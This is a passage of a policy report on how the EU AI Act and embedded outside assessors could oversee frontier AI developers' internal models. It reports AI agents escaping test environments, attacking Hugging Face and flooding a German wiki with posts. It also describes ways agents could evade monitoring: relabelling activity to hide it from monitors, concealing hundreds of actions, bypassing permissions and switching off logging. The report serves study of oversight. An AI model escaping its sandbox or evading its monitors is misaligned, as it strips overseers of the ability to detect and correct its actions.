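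The 21 days are the only part of this route to a fine with a fixed minimum length, so any estimate of the total depends on assumptions. The first row of the table is based on the AI Office's first requests. It was still analysing the answers 77 days after it sent those requests. Rows marked "assumed" are rough guesses for a case in which both sides work quickly.

| Stage | Days | Basis |
|---|---|---|
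| Request, answers and analysis | 77 | First requests, analysis unfinished |
| Access to the model and evaluation | 60 | Assumed |
| Drafting the preliminary findings | 60 | Assumed |
| The company's written answer | 21 | Legal minimum |
| Final decision | 60 | Assumed |
| Total | 278 | |

Nine months is therefore optimistic. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission took almost two years to fine the social network X after opening proceedings in December 2023. A contested AI case could easily take as long.

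A fine may make companies more careful, but it comes too late to prevent a harm that becomes irreversible within months. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The article that creates this power sets no waiting period, so in principle the Commission could act as fast as the US government did in June against Claude Fable 5. But it must first find, at least provisionally, that the provider has broken the Act. If a company uses a model only internally, the Commission would also have to settle whether the Act applies at all.

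### When the duties begin

The AI Act mainly regulates products, and its duties begin when a product reaches the market. Article 2(1) covers companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, even free of charge. An AI system is an application built around a model, such as a coding assistant. The Act also covers companies that put a system into service in the EU for their own use, but it has no equivalent wording for models.

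Two exclusions narrow the scope further. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before it reaches the market or enters service. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used before release "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities", as quoted in *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024).

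On a narrow reading, the Act does not cover a model that its developer has never supplied to anyone in the EU. This would exclude the internal research model that OpenAI named as the main driver of the Hugging Face attack. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, published in The New Indian Express, reports that four members of the European Parliament read the Act this way and want to close the gap. One of them, Brando Benifei, helped negotiate the Act, so his reading is hard to dismiss as a misunderstanding.

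The Commission disagrees. It told Tech Policy Press that providers must manage systemic risks from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

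The Act offers some support for the view that it covers models before their release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, which it often learns before training ends. This duty would make little sense if the Act covered models only after release. Under Recital 97, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

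Kwon and Casper describe another route. A company's staff can do little with a bare model, so the company usually connects it to tools, code and infrastructure, which makes it part of an AI system. If the company puts that system into service for its own use, Recital 97 treats the model as placed on the market. Kwon and Casper also argue that the research exemption is meant for cases such as models built to study misbehaviour, and doesn't cover using AI to speed up commercial product development.

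This route works best for staff in Europe, because the Act refers to putting a system into service in the EU. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines two other possibilities. The Act also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and some companies elsewhere if their system's output is used in the EU. An American developer might therefore be covered if engineers in a European office used its unreleased system, or if code written by the system ended up in a European customer's product. Pistillo weighs these arguments against the exclusions and calls the question open.

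An agent's break-ins at real companies do not settle the question either. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent's escape from a simulated test fits this definition poorly. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that lawyers have not agreed how far the office's powers extend to unreleased models.

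The Commission's reading is strongest for a model that the developer later releases in the EU, because duties covering the whole lifecycle could then apply to its training. For a model that stays in California, the reading relies heavily on the preamble, which can help a court interpret an article but cannot create a duty on its own. A developer that challenged the reading would have a respectable case, and no court has yet ruled on the question.

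### Internal models in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns the Act's general duties into specific measures. Signing is voluntary but gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. The Code's safety and security chapter comes closer than the Act to addressing internal use. According to Pistillo, it lists the ability to automate AI research among the possible sources of systemic risk.

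Signatories to the Code promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to test the model again when they add tools or computing power. But they define their own risk tiers and decide whether a change is large enough to undermine their previous safety case, so the Code shares the weaknesses that Kwon and Casper found in American laws.

A provider gives the Commission a detailed report on a model when it places the model on the market. Charnock and colleagues note that this report must describe how the provider has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, although the Code does not specify how much detail to give. The Commission may therefore learn about internal use, but only at release. According to Pistillo, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. If a company never releases a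 model, the main document officials receive is its general safety framework, which Kwon and Casper describe as a high-level account of processes.

Incident reports are an exception, since signatories must send them at any stage of a model's life. An initial report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. These deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved. The theft of a model's weights counts as a breach even if nobody is hurt, a case that California's law does not cover.

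If the Hugging Face attack counted as a serious breach, OpenAI's report was due by 25 July, five days after it found that its own agents were probably responsible. The exact date of OpenAI's first notice is not public, but both it and Anthropic had briefed the Commission on their hacking incidents by 31 July, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission could not yet fine anyone at that point.

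OpenAI reported other incidents to the Commission late or not at all. Soares reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI had failed to file a required report about a May incident, in which OpenAI's models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI's agents also wrote about 18,000 posts on a German wiki over two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that this was not clearly a security breach or a serious harm, so no deadline obviously applied. OpenAI eventually filed a report, but the Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

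### The AI Office's staff

The AI Office employs around 125 people, according to AFP. That number is a misleading measure of its capacity to test models, because the office also enforces copyright and transparency rules for models, some of the Act's bans on harmful uses, and rules for AI systems on very large online platforms.

The European Commission can draw on outside experts. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser for work that includes model testing. The Commission may appoint panel members directly to evaluate a model, or choose other experts through an open call. To protect their independence, it must check whether they had contracts with the provider in at least the previous 12 months.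 In 2025 it also advertised contracts worth about €9 million in total for outside specialists to help it assess systemic risks.

Benifei and Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, both say the office needs far more people and technical expertise. The Commission's right to inspect weights and hosting infrastructure is of little use without engineers who know what to look for. However, the office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with providers to report violations, and one informed employee could direct a small staff to the right records.

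### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's date seems more likely because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents providers before the regulator. The Office asked more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data about transparency and copyright. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent testing and how they monitor models after release.

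Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported at the time that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, would not name the companies. By October she had confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the requests as a response to the two companies' hacking incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews story, the AI Office had decided that the documents the companies had already disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

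Virkkunen's later account suggests that the first questions were more general. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the companies had answered them, and that on 6 November the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions specifically about incidents. The Commission wanted to know how many there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. It has not published any of the answers.

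The Commission, which has the widest formal powers in any of these cases, was still asking for a basic list of incidents in its November questions, 116 days after the Hugging Face attack ended. Virkkunen said it had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. The Commission could open investigations next, but as far as is publicly known it has not evaluated a model under the Act, ordered interim measures or fined a developer.

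### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

Europe's experience with Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of the Mythos 5 model that the US government took offline in June, shows how hard it can be to obtain a restricted American model. According to a Reuters report carried by the radio station KFGO, the Commission said in May that OpenAI had offered it access on its own initiative, but that its talks with Anthropic were not yet at a stage where it could speculate about access. The Next Web reports that Anthropic agreed in June to share Mythos, after the EU had sought it for months. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, another AFP report, says that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, eventually received permission to test it.

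This is an imperfect test of the AI Act, because most of the negotiation took place before the Commission could enforce the Act. The Commission could now set a deadline and fine Anthropic for missing it, if the Act covers a model that only selected partners can use.

However, Anthropic could not decide alone, because the US government had tightly restricted Mythos outside the United States. If the Commission had demanded access to Mythos 5 while the June export controls were in force, Anthropic could have faced a European fine for refusing access and American criminal penalties for granting it without a licence. An EU official told AFP that similar access problems could arise again.

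### How far market access gives Europe leverage

The argument for strong European leverage is that developers want to sell in one of the world's largest markets and can do so only on the EU's terms. Developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. As Righini put it, "A US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach." Because the Commission calculates fines on worldwide turnover, a company cannot limit its exposure by keeping its European business small. The developers did answer the AI Office's first requests, which suggests that they take it seriously.

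The opposing argument is that a developer can postpone its European release and use the model at home in the meantime. Meta withheld an advanced version of its Llama model from the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. Suppose a developer starts using a model internally on day 0, then releases it in the United States on day 120 and in the EU on day 300. On the narrow reading of the Act, the Commission would gain its powers over that model only on day 300, too late to prevent a harm that became irreversible on day 120.

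Delay is expensive for a company that earns its money from customers, which in this example loses six months of European sales. The company loses much less if the model's main value is in speeding up its own research. Control over market access therefore gives the EU strong leverage over chatbots and coding tools but little over the internal systems that outsiders know least about. The developer may also keep selling older models in Europe while using the newer one to build their successors.

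Removing a model from the European market would also not necessarily protect Europeans from it. An agent running on a server in California can attack a company in Paris whether or not anyone in France can buy access to the model behind it. Pandit told Soares that a provider could also say it had fixed the problem, or had shut down the model and switched to another. He suggested that regulators spell out what they could require instead, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has solved its safety problems. Cutting off access would address the cause more directly than a sales ban, but applying it to an unreleased model would again depend on the Commission's broad reading of the Act.

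Using the powers could also harm Europe. President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. The EU official who spoke to AFP admitted that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology.

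## Embedded assessors inside AI developers

The European Commission has not yet used its power to demand employee-like access to a model. Anthropic and OpenAI have already given some of that access to independent researchers, whom they invited in as embedded assessors. These assessors could learn of a problem long before any official does, but they inform only the company unless they can report to a government body that can act.

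### What an assessor can see from inside

Most outside evaluators, such as the government testing bodies, only send requests to a model and study its answers, usually through an application programming interface (API). An embedded assessor can also examine how the company uses and monitors the model.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, describe three sources of evidence:

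- infrastructure, such as monitoring systems, unreleased models and the closed environments, or sandboxes, in which agents run;
- staff, whom assessors can interview, watch at work and join in meetings;
- documents, such as agent logs, incident reports and board minutes.

Embedded assessors can check a company's policies against its logs and what its staff tell them. Suppose a company promises in its policy that staff will review every alarm within a day. The logs may show that some alarms waited a week, and an engineer may explain that her team ignores one type of alarm because it is nearly always false. An outsider who saw only the policy would have no reason to doubt it.

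METR ran the first pilot at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. These systems covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity and hid it from the monitors. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An API test could not have found it, because the flaw was in the monitoring and not in the model. METR also found a bug that left some agents' helpers unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours.

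Embedded assessors can also study a model during training. In one stage of training OpenAI's o3, signs that the model suspected it was being tested rose from 2% to more than 20%, according to research that Charnock and colleagues cite. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so a good result from the finished version is weaker evidence of how it normally behaves. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason not to rely on final tests, and also argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model.

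In the delay model's example, the company tells an embedded assessor about a warning sign. An assessor may notice the sign before the company does, but only by looking at the right logs.

Assessors who are in place before an incident can also start investigating sooner, because they have already signed the necessary agreements. METR and Redwood Research had no such head start when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, and they could not query the model involved.

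### GovAI's design

Charnock, who led the April proposal on disclosing internal use, published the design with co-authors in September. It answers seven questions that a developer and its assessors should settle before they start.

| Question | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| What do assessors examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment |
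| How do they gather information? | From infrastructure, staff and documents, with the access of employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously |
| When do they investigate? | Throughout, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules agreed in advance on access, security, independence and legal protection |
| What do they publish? | Detailed reports at least every quarter |
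| Where do they take serious findings? | To a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body |

Assessors would test whether the company's monitoring systems cover important activity, recognise harmful behaviour and raise alarms that someone reviews in time. For security, they would check whether an agent can escape its sandbox or obtain data and computing power that its task does not require.

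Alignment is harder to assess. Assessors would test versions of a model saved during training and look for training tasks that reward cheating. They would also judge whether the company's methods will still work on its models in three, six and twelve months. A second opinion could be valuable. For example, Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in an experimental version of its model Opus that showed a strong tendency to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face.

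Part of the case for continuous assessment is the gap that Kwon and Casper identified between fixed assessments and changing systems. A company that knows the date of a visit can also prepare for it. But continuous assessment takes more staff, and assessors who spend years in one company may grow too close to it. The GovAI researchers suggest that colleagues outside the company review the assessors' findings. Until there are enough assessors, the researchers would accept periodic reviews, with follow-up after major events.

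### Apollo's test of safety claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published nine days after GovAI's paper, proposes a narrower method in which assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims. Apollo focuses on scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer to pursue unintended goals.

Suppose a developer claims that its monitors catch 95% of attempts by agents to switch off their own logging. An assessor could stage 200 such attempts. If the claim is right, the monitors should catch about 190. If they catch only 150, the claim is almost certainly false, and people without technical expertise can understand why.

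Such clear results are the method's main advantage. Its weakness is that a developer helps choose what the assessors test, and can limit their testing by making few claims. GovAI's broader access would make it easier to find problems that no claim covers. The two methods would work well together, with some staff testing claims while others look for unexpected problems.

### Who hears about a finding

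Under GovAI's design, an assessor first tells the designated senior employee, who must oversee the company's response. Serious or unresolved problems go to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A government would hear only of particularly serious problems that these bodies had failed to resolve. The researchers would postpone even this step because they fear that developers would refuse to admit assessors who might report them to the state. Assessors would keep any legal right they have to act as whistleblowers.

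Apollo's design relies on public reports, which officials may have to wait for. In the delay model's example, a harm becomes irreversible on day 120. Officials with an embedded assessor need 5 days to learn of a warning sign and 25 more to act on it. The table adds invented deadlines of 14 days for the senior employee's response and 30 days for the board's.

| How officials hear | Time to learn | Total delay | Effective point of no return |
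|---|---|---|---|
| The assessor tells them directly | 5 days | 30 days | day 90 |
| The assessor tells them after the senior employee and the board fail to act | 49 days | 74 days | day 46 |
| They read the next quarterly report, in the worst case | 95 days | 120 days | day 0 |
| The assessor may tell only the company | No limit | No limit | None |

In one actual case, the delay was close to the quarterly figure. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's programming agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page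 report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October. If officials relied on that summary, they learned of the weaknesses 72 to 93 days after the researchers found them.

Telling the company about a problem is often enough to get it fixed. OpenAI said it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, although METR and Redwood had not verified this. No government could have ordered Anthropic to fix its monitoring bug within 24 hours. A separate channel to officials matters when the company disagrees about the danger, as Anthropic did over the June jailbreak, or when the remedy is expensive, as pausing a large training run would be. In those cases the company has the strongest reasons to delay, and under the current designs it controls how soon anyone else finds out.

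### Pledges and the White House accord

Amodei promised on 12 September that Anthropic would host an outside team with "ongoing access", desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. He proposed letting the company redact information that was sensitive for security, legal or commercial reasons, or that belonged to others, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would also admit assessors with employee-like access.

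On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported. The one-page accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding", according to CNBC (2026). An auditor who visits once a year would arguably satisfy this wording, so the accord commits the companies to less than Amodei and Altman had already promised.

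Anthropic's first embedded assessors came from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. By mid-October, Anthropic had also agreed to give six METR researchers employee-level access. The security specialists quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* mostly praised the announcement.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the division of work:

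- Apollo will examine whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward).
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will analyse them during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

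According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* summarises a TechCrunch story on the limits of the arrangement. Apollo may examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and may speak only to employees whom OpenAI selects, though it can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence Apollo publishes.

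Critics say OpenAI has retreated from Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they lack employee-like access. He notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the agreements' terms support much of the criticism. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

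These are still early agreements, and Apollo calls its own an ambitious first step. Apollo's right to explain publicly what it could not examine may be the most useful term, because readers could otherwise take a narrow review as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the time of the accord, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

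Both men said OpenAI had objected to their contact with outside organisations. Korbak wrote that the only reason the company gave him was the way he had communicated with METR, and that it didn't say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

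OpenAI disputes their account. It said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns and remained committed to embedding assessors, as Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reported. OpenAI has not published its evidence because it usually keeps employment matters private, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

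The dismissals could weaken embedded assessment in either case, because much of its value comes from employees explaining things that no document records. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said former colleagues feared that their personal phones would be searched for messages to outsiders. Charnock and colleagues had warned two weeks earlier that staff might censor themselves around assessors or move sensitive discussions elsewhere. A written rule on what employees may tell an assessor would protect honest staff and help a company prove a real leak.

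### Who pays and who may publish

A company that pays its own assessors can reward mild reports with more work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two firms have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An open letter from evaluators opposes such ties. Anthropic said it was paying because the work was urgent, and that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long run.

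Nonprofit evaluators that refuse payment from developers still need access from them. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, said evaluators had told her they were careful because they wanted to be let back in. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compared this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted.

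Pooled funding would stop developers from paying their assessors directly, but a developer could still choose a more lenient assessor or restrict a critical one's access. California's experts suggested a better remedy, having state officials assign assessors to companies. Limits on assessors' later employment would also help. For example, certain senior US bank examiners may not take paid work from a bank they supervised until a year after they leave their agency.

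Control over publication has varied. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR publish a report on their internal practices without needing their approval. In the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. GovAI's researchers want assessors to keep editorial control and to say whether redactions affect their conclusions. They strongly prefer this to an exit clause, which would let a company block publication, though they accept that such clauses might attract reluctant companies. Exit clauses would work badly for a government that depends on published reports, because the companies most likely to use them would be those with the worst findings.

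### Too few people

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The $71 million is about seven times the US testing centre's regular annual budget, though the commitments may cover several years.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its assessors to bank examiners, and Krell pointed out that large banks host whole teams of examiners. He said six people with employee-level access would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and he recommended that Anthropic add assessors as its models become more capable.

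Assessors can use AI to read what they cannot read themselves, but this has drawbacks. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' analyses often missed key details or were wrong and overconfident. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues write in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that these tools also need to be evaluated, and that testing some agents on a single set of hacking tasks costs tens of thousands of dollars.

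Even one or two assessors can find serious gaps in a developer's monitoring. One person did so at Anthropic in three weeks, and two people found several at OpenAI. Both reviews covered a narrow set of systems, which suggests that small teams should examine the monitors and sample their output instead of trying to read everything. Neither review could offer assurance about the rest of the company.

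### Secrets and legal risk

Developers worry that assessors will carry secrets to competitors. Charnock and colleagues reply that embedding can be safer than remote access, because a company does not have to send passwords for its most sensitive systems over the internet. The company can give assessors its own laptops, log what they open and check the notes they take away. OpenAI did much of this during the summer review. The GovAI paper also points out that an assessor under a cooling-off rule may pose less risk than an employee, who may be able to join a competitor immediately.

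A harder problem is that admitting assessors could create evidence for a developer's opponents in a lawsuit. After a data breach at Capital One, a US federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. A competitor that refuses assessors creates no such evidence, so a voluntary system puts careful companies at a disadvantage. This is a good argument for making assessment compulsory.

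### Inspectors in other industries

Nuclear regulators and bank supervisors have placed officials inside companies for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, keeps examiners permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Unlike embedded AI assessors, these officials work for agencies that can punish the company.

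Resident inspectors have still missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, where the NRC had resident inspectors, discovered that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid in one spot. Congress's audit office concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have identified the corrosion but had worked from inaccurate and incomplete information.

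Government supervisors can also learn of a problem early and still act too late, as happened at Wells Fargo and Silicon Valley Bank. Wells Fargo employees opened accounts that customers had not requested, and regulators fined the bank in 2016. A 2017 review by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency found that its own examiners had known in 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices and had not followed them up properly. The Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

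These cases show that inspectors can fail even when they have both permanent access and legal power. They don't show how often inspectors succeed, because a fault that an inspector catches early rarely becomes famous.

Boeing's arrangement is closer to the current AI ones. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees check aircraft designs on its behalf. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. A House committee reported in 2020 that some of these employees knew of safety concerns and did not pass them on to the FAA. They depended on Boeing's managers. Congress then required the FAA to approve the individuals who do this work, whereas OpenAI often approves its own assessors.

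Assessors from METR or Apollo are more independent than Boeing's employees were, because the developer does not employ them and they can publish their findings. But Boeing's employees had a formal duty to the regulator, while an AI assessor who finds a dangerous fault today has no comparable duty to any government.

### Laws on assessors

Illinois has gone furthest towards compulsory outside checks. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. This is much weaker than embedding, because a problem that began the day after one audit could go unexamined for a year. An auditor who checks compliance also has less reason to look for unexpected dangers. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned in general that organisations tend to do the minimum when assessments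 exist only to satisfy the law.

California passed two laws on AI assessors in September. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. As the Governor describes them, neither law requires a developer to admit an assessor. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have the government license similar verification organisations. CNBC reported that OpenAI supports that provision, and that Fathom, the policy nonprofit that proposed the idea, had helped draft the bill.

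Governor Newsom also asked a group of experts whether California should make embedding compulsory. Their recommendations, released on 18 November, call for "mandatory ongoing third-party oversight" throughout training, development and deployment. The governor's summary does not specify whether the assessors would work inside the companies. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which summarises an Anadolu Agency report, licensed assessors would have sufficient access to the models and give state regulators their unredacted findings.

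The state could also order a shutdown, effective immediately, if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of a model. A developer could ask a court to suspend the order. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, so they could demand a narrower remedy than the federal government had available against Claude Fable 5. The recommendations would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

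Of these proposals, only this one connects an assessor's findings directly to a government with the power to stop a model. If assessors reported serious findings immediately, it would move the state in the example above from the quarterly-report row of the table to the first row. But the high standard of evidence could lengthen the time officials need to understand a warning, since an early sign is rarely compelling on its own.

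The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Lawmakers can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).
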